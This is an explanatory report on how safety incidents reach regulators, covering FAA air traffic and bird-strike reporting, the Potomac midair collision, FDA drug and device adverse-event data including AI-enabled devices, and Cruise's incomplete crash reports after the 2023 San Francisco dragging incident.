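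Controllers' own reports were still needed alongside the radar. About half of the events that controllers reported in confidence through ATSAP were missing from the FAA's official database, so managers at the facilities involved didn't know about them. Some of these events were not losses of separation, so this doesn't mean that the official count missed half of all errors. The inspector general wanted the FAA to add the missing losses of separation to the database. The FAA cited legal and technical obstacles and said that radar caught the vast majority of them. But the inspector general knew of no attempt to match the two sets of records, and equipment at some places, including Honolulu and San Juan, didn't work with the detection program.

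### How many bird strikes go unreported?

Pilots and airports in the United States report collisions with birds and other animals voluntarily. They seldom have reason to fear punishment for hitting a bird. Yet *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1* (Dolbeer, 2009) cites comparisons with some airlines' and airports' own records suggesting that only about 20 per cent of strikes in the 1990s reached the FAA's database.

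For 2004–2008, Dolbeer estimated the reporting rate another way. He assumed that 27 airports with well-established wildlife programmes reported every strike, and that the other airports certified for airline service had the same strike rate. The 27 airports reported 29.23 strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings, while the others reported about 7. The traffic-weighted average for all of them was 11.29, or 39 per cent of 29.23, so he estimated that 39 per cent of strikes were reported.

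Both assumptions are doubtful. Even a good programme misses some strikes, which would make 39 per cent too high. But an airport may have hired a biologist because it had a lot of birds, which would make the figure too low. Dolbeer's data on strikes that damaged an aircraft suggest that the 27 airports did have more strikes. Relative to traffic, they reported 3.6 times as many damaging strikes as other airports in the same states. If every airport reported nearly all its damaging strikes, and a strike was equally likely to do damage anywhere, then the other airports were reporting about 80 per cent of all their strikes, rather than the 22 per cent that Dolbeer's method implies. Dolbeer thought that the other airports were also failing to report some damaging strikes, so the true rate is probably between 22 and 80 per cent.

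An engine manufacturer's records provide a more direct test. Of the bird strikes it recorded in its engines in 1990–1994, 43 per cent also appeared in the FAA's database. By 2004–2008, the share was 83 per cent. That confirms the improvement, but people are more likely to report a bird in an engine, which is a serious event, than a small bird that hits the nose and does no damage.

Later estimates are higher still. FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) cites Dolbeer's finding that 91 per cent of strikes on commercial aircraft at certified airports were reported in 2009–2013. For all civil aviation in the same years, AINonline (2015) gives his estimate as 47 per cent. The two figures are compatible because private pilots at small airfields rarely report strikes. Better reporting can't explain all of the increase from 39 to 91 per cent, since the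 annual number of reports grew by only about half between 2008 and 2013, from 7,516 to 11,399. Unless strikes became much rarer, much of the increase must come from a different method or from leaving out private aircraft.

Damaging strikes are more likely to get into the database because they are hard to ignore. A mechanic has to repair the aircraft, and the airline may have to cancel flights. Large airports have staff who search the runways and know how to file a report. In 2024, airport staff filed 63 per cent of all reports, including those that began with a dead bird on the ground, while pilots filed 18 per cent. Most small airfields lack such staff, so they tend to report a strike only when it has caused damage. In Dolbeer's data, about half of the strikes reported from small airfields had damaged the aircraft, compared with 11 per cent at certified airports. Taken at face value, those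 figures would suggest that birds at small airfields are several times as dangerous.

The same difference helps explain the trend since 2000. The rate of reported strikes on commercial aircraft at certified airports has more than tripled, while the rate of damaging strikes has risen by only 4 per cent. The average weight of the birds in the reports has fallen from 0.76 to 0.27 kg, which suggests people now report small birds they would once have ignored. Better wildlife control at airports has probably also kept damage down. Similarly, if robotaxi filings multiply while serious injuries per mile stay level, the cars may not have become worse.

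Dolbeer argued that a 39 per cent reporting rate was enough to follow national trends, and advised against making reports compulsory. His view is reasonable for finding out which species do the most damage, but following trends depends on the reporting rate staying the same, and by his own estimates it had roughly doubled. Reported strikes per flight were about 3.2 times as high in 2004–2008 as in 1990–1994. If the reporting rate rose from 20 to 39 per cent between those periods, actual strikes per flight rose only by a factor of about 1.6.

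### Close encounters over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB found that the FAA and the Army both failed to use safety data that could have warned them.

In March 2025, the public radio station KBIA (2025) reported on an early NTSB analysis, which found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane came close to each other near the airport, or about 13 a day. In 85 of them, the two were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. These counts are preliminary. According to Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, later estimates conflicted with the first ones, and the NTSB set up a group to document what data had existed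 and who could see them. Airline pilots had also described encounters with helicopters there in voluntary reports to NASA.

Before the accident, the FAA was monitoring collision risk across the country, partly through a programme in which airlines and others pool their data. An FAA official told the NTSB that this monitoring had not singled out the airport. The analyses had combined all traffic at each airport and did not examine helicopters separately. In the early figures, the 85 closest encounters were about one in every 11,000 commercial take-offs and landings, and an average over all traffic could easily hide a problem of that size.

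The Army, by contrast, collected very little data. The helicopter's brigade had no flight-data monitoring, safety-action programme or line operations safety audits, although the Defense Department required all three. Its commander said that the brigade would learn of a helicopter flying at the wrong height only if the FAA or the crew reported it. Crews could not report an error they hadn't noticed. When a helicopter set off the collision alarm in an airliner's cockpit, nobody routinely told the helicopter's operator. The FAA had a scheme for sharing confidential reports between controllers and airlines, but it did not include military and civilian helicopter operators in the area.

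In November 2024, two months before the collision, Army inspectors rated the battalion's safety management 94 per cent compliant. The NTSB could not determine how they reached that score. The battalion's brigade had none of the three required programmes, so it is hard to see how a demanding inspection could have produced it.

More reporting might have helped the Army, but the FAA already had records that it failed to use. The NTSB found, in the probable cause statement that Skores quotes for CNN, that the FAA's failings included not regularly reviewing helicopter routes and the available data, and not acting on recommendations. An AI developer or its regulator would make a similar mistake if it kept a database of incidents but nobody broke them down by place, software version or type of encounter.

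### Does protection from punishment buy candour?

Aviation's confidential programmes rest on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The people involved in an incident know things that instruments and observers don't record.
2. Many of them will keep quiet if a report could cost them their licence or their job.
3. A credible promise of protection removes that fear.
4. Without the fear, people have enough reason to report.
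5. Safety gains more from what the reports teach than it loses when some mistakes go unpunished.

Therefore, regulators should protect people who report their own mistakes.

The claim about knowledge is the easiest to accept, because controllers volunteered many events that their managers had never heard of. There is also evidence that fear and pressure keep people quiet. At Dallas/Fort Worth, the inspector general found that managers had created incentives for staff not to identify errors.

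Whether pilots believe a promise of protection depends on who makes it. NASA is easier to trust with a confession than the FAA because it has no power to punish them. The Army let its personnel report near misses anonymously but gave them no immunity. Anonymity is weaker protection in a small unit, where colleagues can often work out who was flying on a particular night.

The weakest assumption is that people will report once they have nothing to fear. People had little to fear from reporting bird strikes, yet they left about four in five unreported in the 1990s. Reporting improved as airports hired biologists and trained their staff to report strikes. Immunity may be necessary for some reports, but someone also has to make reporting easy and part of the job.

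FAA guidance quoted by the NTSB balances learning and punishment by withholding protection from intentional misconduct and gross negligence, which keeps some deterrence. Confidential reports are also harder to use. Confidentiality may have encouraged controllers to report, but it helped keep their reports out of the FAA's official count, because the FAA gave legal concerns as a reason for excluding them.

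The argument applies less clearly to a company. A pilot has a strong reason to want hazards fixed because the next accident could kill the pilot too, while the managers of a robotaxi company are not in the car. But shared danger can't be essential to self-reporting, since air traffic controllers work safely on the ground and still report their mistakes.

A more important difference is that a pilot who confesses both knows what happened and is personally protected by the promise of immunity. In a company, an engineer may know about a fault while a lawyer decides whether to disclose it and the shareholders bear the cost. Immunity removes most of what a pilot fears but only part of what a company fears, because a regulator can promise not to fine the company but can't protect it from lawsuits, bad publicity or lost customers. Nor could the regulator responsibly promise to leave dangerous cars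 on the road.

Airlines voluntarily share their data in confidence through the pooling programme that the FAA used, and the MITRE Corporation, a third party, helps to gather and analyse the data. Each airline learns from the others' problems without seeing which airline had them. Developers of self-driving cars could do the same, but the public couldn't check the data, and a regulator could overlook a local danger in them, as the FAA did in Washington.

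The argument applies better to a developer's employees than to the developer. The remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals was in much the same position as an air traffic controller. That person might be able to explain what the screen showed and how much time there was to answer, but might reasonably fear being fired for it. A body with no power to punish could take confidential reports from remote assistants, test drivers and engineers. The company would still have to report crashes or face fines, even if regulators reduced the fines for firms that confess. The regulator could then compare the company's filings with its employees' reports.

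## What has drug and device safety learned from company and public reports?

A drug company usually learns that its product has harmed someone only when a patient, doctor or pharmacist tells it. Most of the company reports that reach the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, therefore began with someone outside the company. Waymo, by contrast, can search its own recordings for illegal passes of school buses.

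### How a suspected reaction reaches the FDA

Suppose a man taking a new drug develops severe muscle pain. He or his doctor can tell the FDA, tell the manufacturer, or do nothing, since US law doesn't require either of them to report. A report from either is called a spontaneous report, meaning an unsolicited account of suspected harm, and it doesn't have to show that the drug caused the harm. The manufacturer must forward the reports it receives to the FDA. For the most urgent class of report, it has 15 days from learning of the event, as Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* explains.

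Manufacturers submitted 97 per cent of the reports that the FDA received in the year to March 2014, according to the trade magazine Drug Topics. In most of these cases, a patient or clinician noticed the harm and suspected the drug, and the company then wrote up and filed the account. Many of Ford's Level 2 crash reports also began with an account from the driver. The company mainly affects how quickly and how fully the regulator receives the account.

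Companies sometimes submit urgent reports late. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Stanford examined more than 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to 2014 and found that 160,383, just under 10 per cent, missed the 15-day deadline. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that 40,464 of the late reports involved a death, and that reports involving a death were more likely to be late. Companies may have taken longer to investigate deaths, but those are the cases a regulator most needs to hear about early.

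In March 2026 the FDA began replacing its separate databases with one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The old databases received about 6 million reports a year on products of all kinds. The new one publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, according to the FDA's announcement. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch did not change what companies have to submit. Outsiders can therefore see reports sooner, but reactions that nobody reports are still missing from the data.

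### How many reactions go unreported?

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected every study they could find that measured what share of reactions go unreported. The 37 studies, from 12 countries, compared the reactions that researchers found by intensive searching, for example among a hospital's patients, with those that had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions had gone unreported.

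The middle half of the under-reporting estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent, which means that only 2 to 18 per cent of reactions were reported. To estimate the number of reactions from the number of reports, an analyst would have to multiply by about 17 at the median, and by about 6 to 50 across that range.

Severity increases reporting less for drug reactions than for car crashes or bird strikes. In general practice, under-reporting was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for the more serious ones. In hospital studies it stayed at 95 per cent even for serious reactions. Sick patients in hospital often have several illnesses and take several drugs, so a doctor may not suspect the drug that caused the reaction, or may think the case too ordinary to report.

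Later estimates vary even more. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared the number of reactions reported to the FDA with the number expected from drug labels and published research. For statins, which lower cholesterol, it estimates that people reported between 0.01 and 44 per cent of expected reactions, depending on the drug and the reaction. For some other drugs, the figure exceeded 100 per cent. That can happen when several people report the same case, when they report harm that the drug didn't cause, or when the expected number was too low.

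Even rare and severe drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin detach. Only 4 per cent of 674 episodes had reached the national monitoring programme. But low reporting isn't inevitable. Staff at one Australian centre had reported about 72 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

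Clinicians may report few adverse drug reactions even when the law requires them to. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions, yet four hospitals with some 55,000 inpatient stays a year were sending about 18 reports annually. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, used the hospitals' billing codes to find admissions that a drug might have caused. They read 814 patient records to reach their target of 200 confirmed cases, and estimated that the four hospitals had about 500 such admissions a year.

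On those figures, the hospitals had been reporting less than 4 per cent. The 500 include overdoses, which many doctors wouldn't think of as reactions, but leaving out the poisonings (28 per cent of the confirmed cases) raises the rate only to about 5 per cent. The work wasn't onerous, taking a median of one minute to screen a record and eight minutes to prepare a report, or very roughly 40 hours for all 200. The hospitals had lacked someone whose job was to look for reactions, and the same lack seems to have held back bird-strike reports at small airfields.

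### Whose reports are more complete?

In 2015 the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit organisation, published an analysis of 847,039 drug reports. The institute counted a report as reasonably complete if it gave the patient's age and sex and the date of the event. According to Pharmafile, 85 per cent of the serious reports that patients and health workers sent directly to the FDA met this undemanding standard, compared with 49.4 per cent of those from manufacturers. *Completeness of Serious Adverse Drug Event Reports* (Moore, Furberg and colleagues, 2016) examined the same question for reports that the FDA received in 2014.

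More recent data from Canada and Britain show the same gap. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions*, which covers 2014 to 2023, scored each report by how many of a few basic facts it contained:

| Who reported | Average completeness, Canada | Average completeness, UK |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 82% | 80% |
| Health professionals | 82% | 82% |
| Drug companies | 57% | 69% |

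Consumers filled in the form about as well as professionals did, but this does not show whether they were right to suspect the drug.

Companies have a partial excuse for incomplete reports, because they must forward even a passing remark from a caller who won't give an age, while someone who writes to a regulator has chosen to report. But at most 15 per cent of the reports from each of the four weakest companies in the 2015 analysis were complete, far below the average for manufacturers. Differences in their callers are unlikely to explain all of that gap, so some companies probably made little effort to follow up.

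Company reports are still indispensable because there are so many of them. If manufacturers send 96 per cent of reports and half of those are complete, the FDA gets about 14 complete reports from companies for each complete report it receives directly.

### Finding a signal without knowing how many people took the drug

Drug reports, like crash filings, come without a measure of exposure, which here would be the number of people who took each drug. Disproportionality analysis avoids the problem by comparing reports with other reports. The analyst checks whether one reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs. Here is an invented example:

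| | Reports of muscle injury | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

Muscle injury accounts for 10 per cent of the reports about the new drug and 1 per cent of the reports about the others. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is one share divided by the other:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = (20 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000) = 10

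If the new drug's reports had the same mix as other drugs' reports, 2 of the 200 would concern muscle injury. There are 20, which is 10 times as many. The 95 per cent interval for this ratio is roughly 6 to 16, so chance is a poor explanation. A similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, is (a × d) ÷ (b × c), which gives 11.

PRRs based on few reports need more care. A drug with only ten reports, one of them for muscle injury, also has a PRR of 10, but the interval runs from about 1.5 to 65. Analysts therefore often add measures that pull the ratio towards 1 when there are few reports. Alshammari, for instance, used four measures to study statins and a type of kidney inflammation in the FDA's reports.

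A PRR of 10 is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. It doesn't show that people who take the drug are ten times as likely to injure their muscles. All 10,200 reports in the table describe suspected harm, so the table leaves out people who took a drug without trouble. The ratio would be the same whether two thousand or two million people had taken the new drug.

The earlier equation for report counts shows why. Write λ₁ and p₁ for the event rate and reporting rate of muscle injury, and λ₂ and p₂ for all other reactions to the new drug. With E for the number of users, the drug's share of muscle reports is:

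a ÷ (a + b) = E × λ₁ × p₁ ÷ (E × λ₁ × p₁ + E × λ₂ × p₂)

E cancels out, so the method works without it. The reporting rates also cancel if they are equal, so it doesn't matter if people report one drug more readily than another, as long as they do so equally for all its reactions. But λ₂ remains. If the manufacturer reformulates the drug so that it causes far fewer headaches and rashes, and b falls from 180 to 30, the PRR rises from 10 to 40, even though muscle injuries are no more common and the drug is safer.

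The FDA has also said that its own database of reports cannot be used to determine how often a reaction occurs. According to Pink Sheet's *AERS Database Cannot Determine Adverse Event Incidence, FDA Says*, the agency said this when it refused a 2001 petition from the consumer group Public Citizen for a prominent warning about muscle breakdown on the labels of all statins.

### Publicity and masking

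Cerivastatin, a statin made by Bayer, shows how much publicity can change the reporting rate. Like other statins, it could cause rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys and be fatal. McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan (2008), in *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA*, estimated the number of cases nationwide by multiplying the rate of hospital cases in a separate patient study by national use of each drug. They then counted the cases reported to the FDA.

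The estimated share of cases that were reported was 5.0 per cent for atorvastatin, 14.2 per cent for simvastatin and 31.2 per cent for cerivastatin. Comparing cerivastatin with atorvastatin by reports per prescription would therefore have exaggerated the difference about sixfold. For cerivastatin, the estimate rose from 14.8 per cent before a warning letter to doctors to 35.0 per cent after it. Specialists call such a rise stimulated reporting. Some of the increase may reflect a real rise in cases, if more patients were taking a higher dose by then, but the letter is the obvious explanation for much of it.

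If the reporting rate for muscle injury in the invented example rose by the same factor of about 2.4 and nothing else changed, *a* would go from 20 to 47 and the PRR from 10 to about 21, even though no more patients were injured. Lawsuits can have a similar effect when litigants file reports.

Masking has the opposite effect. Suppose the comparison group also contains a notorious drug with 1,000 reports, 900 of them for muscle injury. Adding it raises c to 1,000 and d to 10,000, so muscle injury now makes up 9.1 per cent of the comparison reports, and the new drug's PRR falls from 10 to 1.1. The signal disappears even though nothing about the new drug has changed. An analyst can recover it by recalculating without the notorious drug, but must first suspect the problem. Stimulated reporting about one product can therefore hide a hazard in its competitors.

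The same table would work for complaints about self-driving cars. An analyst could compare the share of complaints that involve school buses under a new software version with the share under earlier versions, without knowing the mileage. A week of news stories about school buses would distort the result much as the letter about cerivastatin did.

### Late, misfiled and hidden device reports

Manufacturers also file the great majority of reports on medical devices, such as insulin pumps and heart valves. They must report any death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They normally have 30 days after learning of the event. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators, puts the European Union's limit for deaths at 10 days.

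Clinicians' reports of device problems are voluntary, and many clinicians don't make them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys in which about 45 per cent of health professionals had encountered harm or trouble with a device, but only about 17 per cent had ever reported any. The two figures come from partly different surveys, so the gap between them is only a rough estimate.

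Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked how well manufacturers kept to the deadline. They took 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022 and compared the date on which the company said it had learned of the event with the date on which the FDA received the report:

| When the report arrived | Reports | Share |
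|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* opens with "over 1.2 million" reports that missed the deadline, but that figure includes reports with unusable dates. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, or 16 per cent of those with valid dates. Two-thirds of the late reports were more than six months old when they arrived. Reports of deaths were late less often than reports of other events. About 7 per cent of all death reports were demonstrably late, compared with 14 per cent of malfunction reports.

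Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. BD, one of the largest contributors, told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a search through 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, not from customer complaints that it had delayed reporting. That is a better explanation than concealment, but it means that BD had held evidence of reportable events for up to two years without recognising it. It also shows a weakness in the measure, since a company can look punctual by dating its notice from the day somebody read a record rather than the day the record arrived.

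Reports can also be filed in the wrong category. A manufacturer has to classify an event as a death if the device may have contributed to the death or if the cause is unknown. For *Reporting of Death* (2021), researchers used a language-processing program to search almost three decades of device reports for phrases such as "patient expired", then read samples of the results. They estimated that about 17 per cent of the reports in which a patient died, or 31,552, were in categories such as injury or malfunction. For one heart-valve device, the MitraClip, the share was 97 of 392, according to Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter*.

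How a company classifies a report matters because the FDA routinely reviews every report filed as a death but not every report filed as something else. According to the journalists' consortium ICIJ, the agency replied that a word like "death" in a report doesn't automatically make the event a death for its purposes. That is a fair point, since a patient may die of an illness unrelated to the device. The 17 per cent is therefore an estimate of deaths that appear only in the narrative, and the share that companies filed wrongly must be somewhat lower. Nobody could have made the estimate without the narratives, and car companies may ask NHTSA to withhold theirs.

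Until 2019, the FDA kept some device reports out of its public database. Under a programme called alternative summary reporting, it let certain manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of a separate report for each event. In March 2019 the news service Kaiser Health News reported that companies had filed at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had been filed under the programme. The manufacturers had reported as the FDA allowed, but a surgeon who checked the public record would have been badly misled. The agency ended the programme that year and released the old data.

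Summary reports were a reasonable way to save work, and the FDA still accepts them for many malfunctions. They now appear in the public database, but one entry may cover many events, so counting entries still undercounts malfunctions.

Even with these faults, the reports are useful for discovering problems. They prompted almost half of the FDA's device safety communications from 2011 to 2019, according to MedTech Dive. The regulatory news service RAPS reports that one critic, Tomes, who owns a firm that analyses such reports, wants physicians to report faulty devices directly to the FDA and send a copy to the manufacturer.

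### What the device database holds on AI

The FDA has authorised a growing number of medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. Lunde (2026) reports in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that there were 1,357 by December 2025, and that researchers had tested only three of them on outcomes such as deaths and readmissions. Much of the evidence of harm from these devices therefore has to come from their use.

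Adverse-event reports provide little evidence about deployed AI devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI-enabled devices to only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two product types accounted for 594 of these reports (63 per cent): a laboratory system that identifies bacteria and other microbes, and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app.

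Babic and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the two products are bad. They may have more users, or more diligent manufacturers. Another likely reason is that their mistakes are easy to catch. A laboratory can identify a microbe by a different test, and a person with diabetes can prick a finger again. Users do report wrong results when they have something to compare them with. "Incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result or readings" was the most common problem in the FDA's device reports from June to October 2026, with 250,506 reports, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service.

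Errors in predictions are much harder to detect. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. Nobody can call that a malfunction, because the program allowed for a 20 per cent chance of that result. Now suppose it gives 100 patients the same 80 per cent chance, and only 30 have the disease. The program is plainly wrong, since about 80 of them should have had it. But the doctor who sees any one of the 70 patients without the disease will think the prediction was an acceptable miss, so none of the 70 leads to a report.

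Babic and colleagues describe other failures that leave no single event to report. A program may get gradually worse as the patients change, or do badly for one ethnic group while its average performance stays good. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it and have no reason to tell the manufacturer.

None of the 943 reports gave the event's location, and 32 per cent lacked the date, compared with about 22 per cent for devices in general. Location and date matter more for AI than for a hip implant, because a program's accuracy can depend on the hospital and the software version. Sometimes the manufacturer had tried to find out more, but the user had refused to help or hadn't replied.

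Some entries are also misleading. The database lists two deaths for these devices, both of people who used the glucose monitor, and in both cases the family told the company that the device was unrelated to the death. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient, and the company later blamed a human analyst instead of the software. Babic and colleagues consider that report misclassified as an injury. But the company may have been right to file it, because the FDA's rules list user error among the possible causes of a reportable event. Like the remote assistant who misjudged the school bus in Austin, the analyst helped produce the system's answer.

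A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason not to rely on these reports. It followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Only 52 appeared in the FDA's adverse-event database. Companies recalled 43 devices, and 29 of those had no adverse-event report. The researchers matched records by device and company name, so they may have missed a few. Still, someone watching the public reports would have had no warning about roughly two-thirds of the recalled devices. The companies presumably found those faults through their own testing, or through complaints that they didn't think they had to report.

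### Searching records instead of waiting for reports

Active surveillance means searching the records of all users, or a sample of them, whether or not anyone suspected harm. Insurance claims, the usual source, record both exposure (who received a drug and when) and events (who later went to hospital and why).

Insurance claims eventually confirmed the signal about cerivastatin. In early 2000, Bayer's scientists concluded in internal reports that the drug carried a substantially higher risk of muscle breakdown than other statins, according to Relias Media's *Statins, Rhabdomyolysis, and the FDA*. Bayer withdrew it in August 2001, by which time the FDA had received reports of 31 deaths, according to The Rheumatologist's *Statin-Associated Myopathy*. Graham, Staffa and colleagues (2004), in *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs*, then used claims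 from 11 US health plans to calculate rates. Patients who took one of three other statins alone had about one hospital case a year for every 22,700 people. Those who took cerivastatin with a fibrate, another type of drug for blood fats, had about one a year for every ten people.

That study settled the question, but only three years after the drug had left the market. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a permanent system for such searches, which is called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends them all the same program, and each runs it on its own data and returns the totals. This lets the FDA draw on the records of millions of patients without collecting them.

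One of its early uses was to check a signal about dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. Reports of serious bleeding poured in, far more than for warfarin. But doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, and had little reason to report another case, while bleeding on a new drug was news. In 2012 the FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of the two drugs:

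| Hospital cases per 100,000 days of use | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in the stomach or gut | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The spontaneous reports had apparently suggested the wrong conclusion. But this first comparison was crude because it did not adjust for differences between the patients, and doctors may have given the new drug to healthier people. In 2014 the FDA announced the results of a larger study that did adjust for such differences, covering more than 134,000 older patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Patients on dabigatran had fewer strokes, fewer bleeds inside the skull and fewer deaths, but about 28 per cent more major bleeding in the gut. The reports had therefore been misleading about the drug as a whole but partly right about bleeding in the gut.

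Active surveillance misses harm that never brings anyone to a doctor, and it depends on billing codes that hospitals record for other purposes. Analysts also usually need to know what to look for, and they often get the idea from spontaneous reports. In an editorial published with the study of late device reports, other researchers therefore called the database a useful adjunct to active surveillance, which they wanted Congress to support.

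For AI-enabled devices, the main obstacle is that a claim for a scan usually doesn't record which program helped read it, which version was used or what the program concluded. If hospitals stored those details with the patient's record, an analyst could compare each program's predictions with the diagnoses that followed. A program that gave every patient a probability of 80 per cent would stand out after a hundred patients, even if no doctor had complained about it.

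## How can each kind of report be manipulated, and what keeps it honest?

When a medical device company reports a patient's death as a malfunction, or six months late, the reports alone rarely show whether the company was careless or hiding something. Companies and outsiders can both distort their records in several ways. In the clearest cases, a second record of the same events exposed the distortion.

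### How a company can distort its own record

A false statement is the riskiest way for a company to manipulate its own report, because a single contrary record can disprove it. An omission is safer, since every sentence in the report can still be true. A company can also choose a favourable category for an event and defend the choice as a judgement call, as the device makers could with their misfiled deaths. It can report late and blame a technical fault. Tesla gave that explanation for its late crash reports, and it may have been true. A company can also avoid learning about events it would have to report. Nothing suggests that Ford designed its telematics to miss crashes, but a company that wanted few crashes to report would have little reason to improve a system like Ford's.

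### What Cruise left out

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over, reaching 7 mph and dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had then told the authorities. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, draws on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents. Together with the regulators' own accounts, it shows who learned what:

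| Audience | What Cruise provided | Did it reveal the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, from the night of the crash | A 21-second video that stopped before the Cruise car hit the woman | No |
| NHTSA, meeting on the morning of 3 October | A spoken summary, and a full video that failed to play properly | No |
| California DMV, meeting later that morning | A spoken summary and a video | Cruise did not mention it, and the DMV says the video ended too early |
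| NHTSA, 1:40 p.m. on 3 October | The full 45-second video | Yes |
| NHTSA, 2:37 p.m. on 3 October | The written one-day report | No |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies, 3 October | The full video and a discussion | Yes, according to Cruise's staff |
| NHTSA, about 11 October | The written ten-day report | No |
| NHTSA, 3 November | An updated report | Yes |

The order's form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so the written reports should have covered the dragging. More than 100 employees had received information about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October. According to notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA, a senior lawyer considered it the "biggest issue candidly". But Cruise planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. The paralegal who drafted the one-day report told Quinn Emanuel that he didn't know about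 the dragging, but that senior lawyer was one of two people who had to approve the draft.

For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the injured woman. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring only to her medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean there was no news at all and wrote that there were no updates. This ordinary office misunderstanding put a second incomplete report into the federal record.

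The DMV meeting is harder to reconstruct. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended thought they had shown the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. An examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video but had connection problems. The firm rightly added that this hardly mattered, because nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging. Some employees recalled hearing that a colleague who attended was relieved that the DMV didn't notice, but this is second-hand.

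SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) reports that NHTSA found the omission by watching the video it had requested from Cruise. The DMV then heard about the dragging from NHTSA, a DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023), and received the full video on 13 October. The public apparently first learned of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes quoted Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Forbes had asked Cruise for comment the day before, and Cruise had decided not to respond.

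One of Cruise's self-reports revealed what another had left out. A recording is harder to distort than a written summary, but it only helps if somebody watches it to the end. If NHTSA hadn't told the DMV what it had seen, the DMV might have gone on believing that the car had stayed where it stopped.

### What the omission cost

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It gave two grounds, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In December the California Public Utilities Commission opened its own case with California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), and the fines followed in 2024:

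| Authority | Fine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | $7,500 for each of 15 days of withholding information |
| NHTSA | $1,500,000 | Incomplete one-day and ten-day reports |
| US Attorney's Office | $500,000 | A criminal charge of providing a false record |

Claims Journal (2024) describes the first fine as the maximum the commission could impose. The fines total about $2.1 million, which probably mattered much less to Cruise than losing its permits.

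NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage by zip code, its software updates, and its known traffic violations, whether or not the police had issued a citation. Researchers would like this data from every company. But General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, less than three months after the order, so the requirement can't have produced much data. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added details to four of them, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

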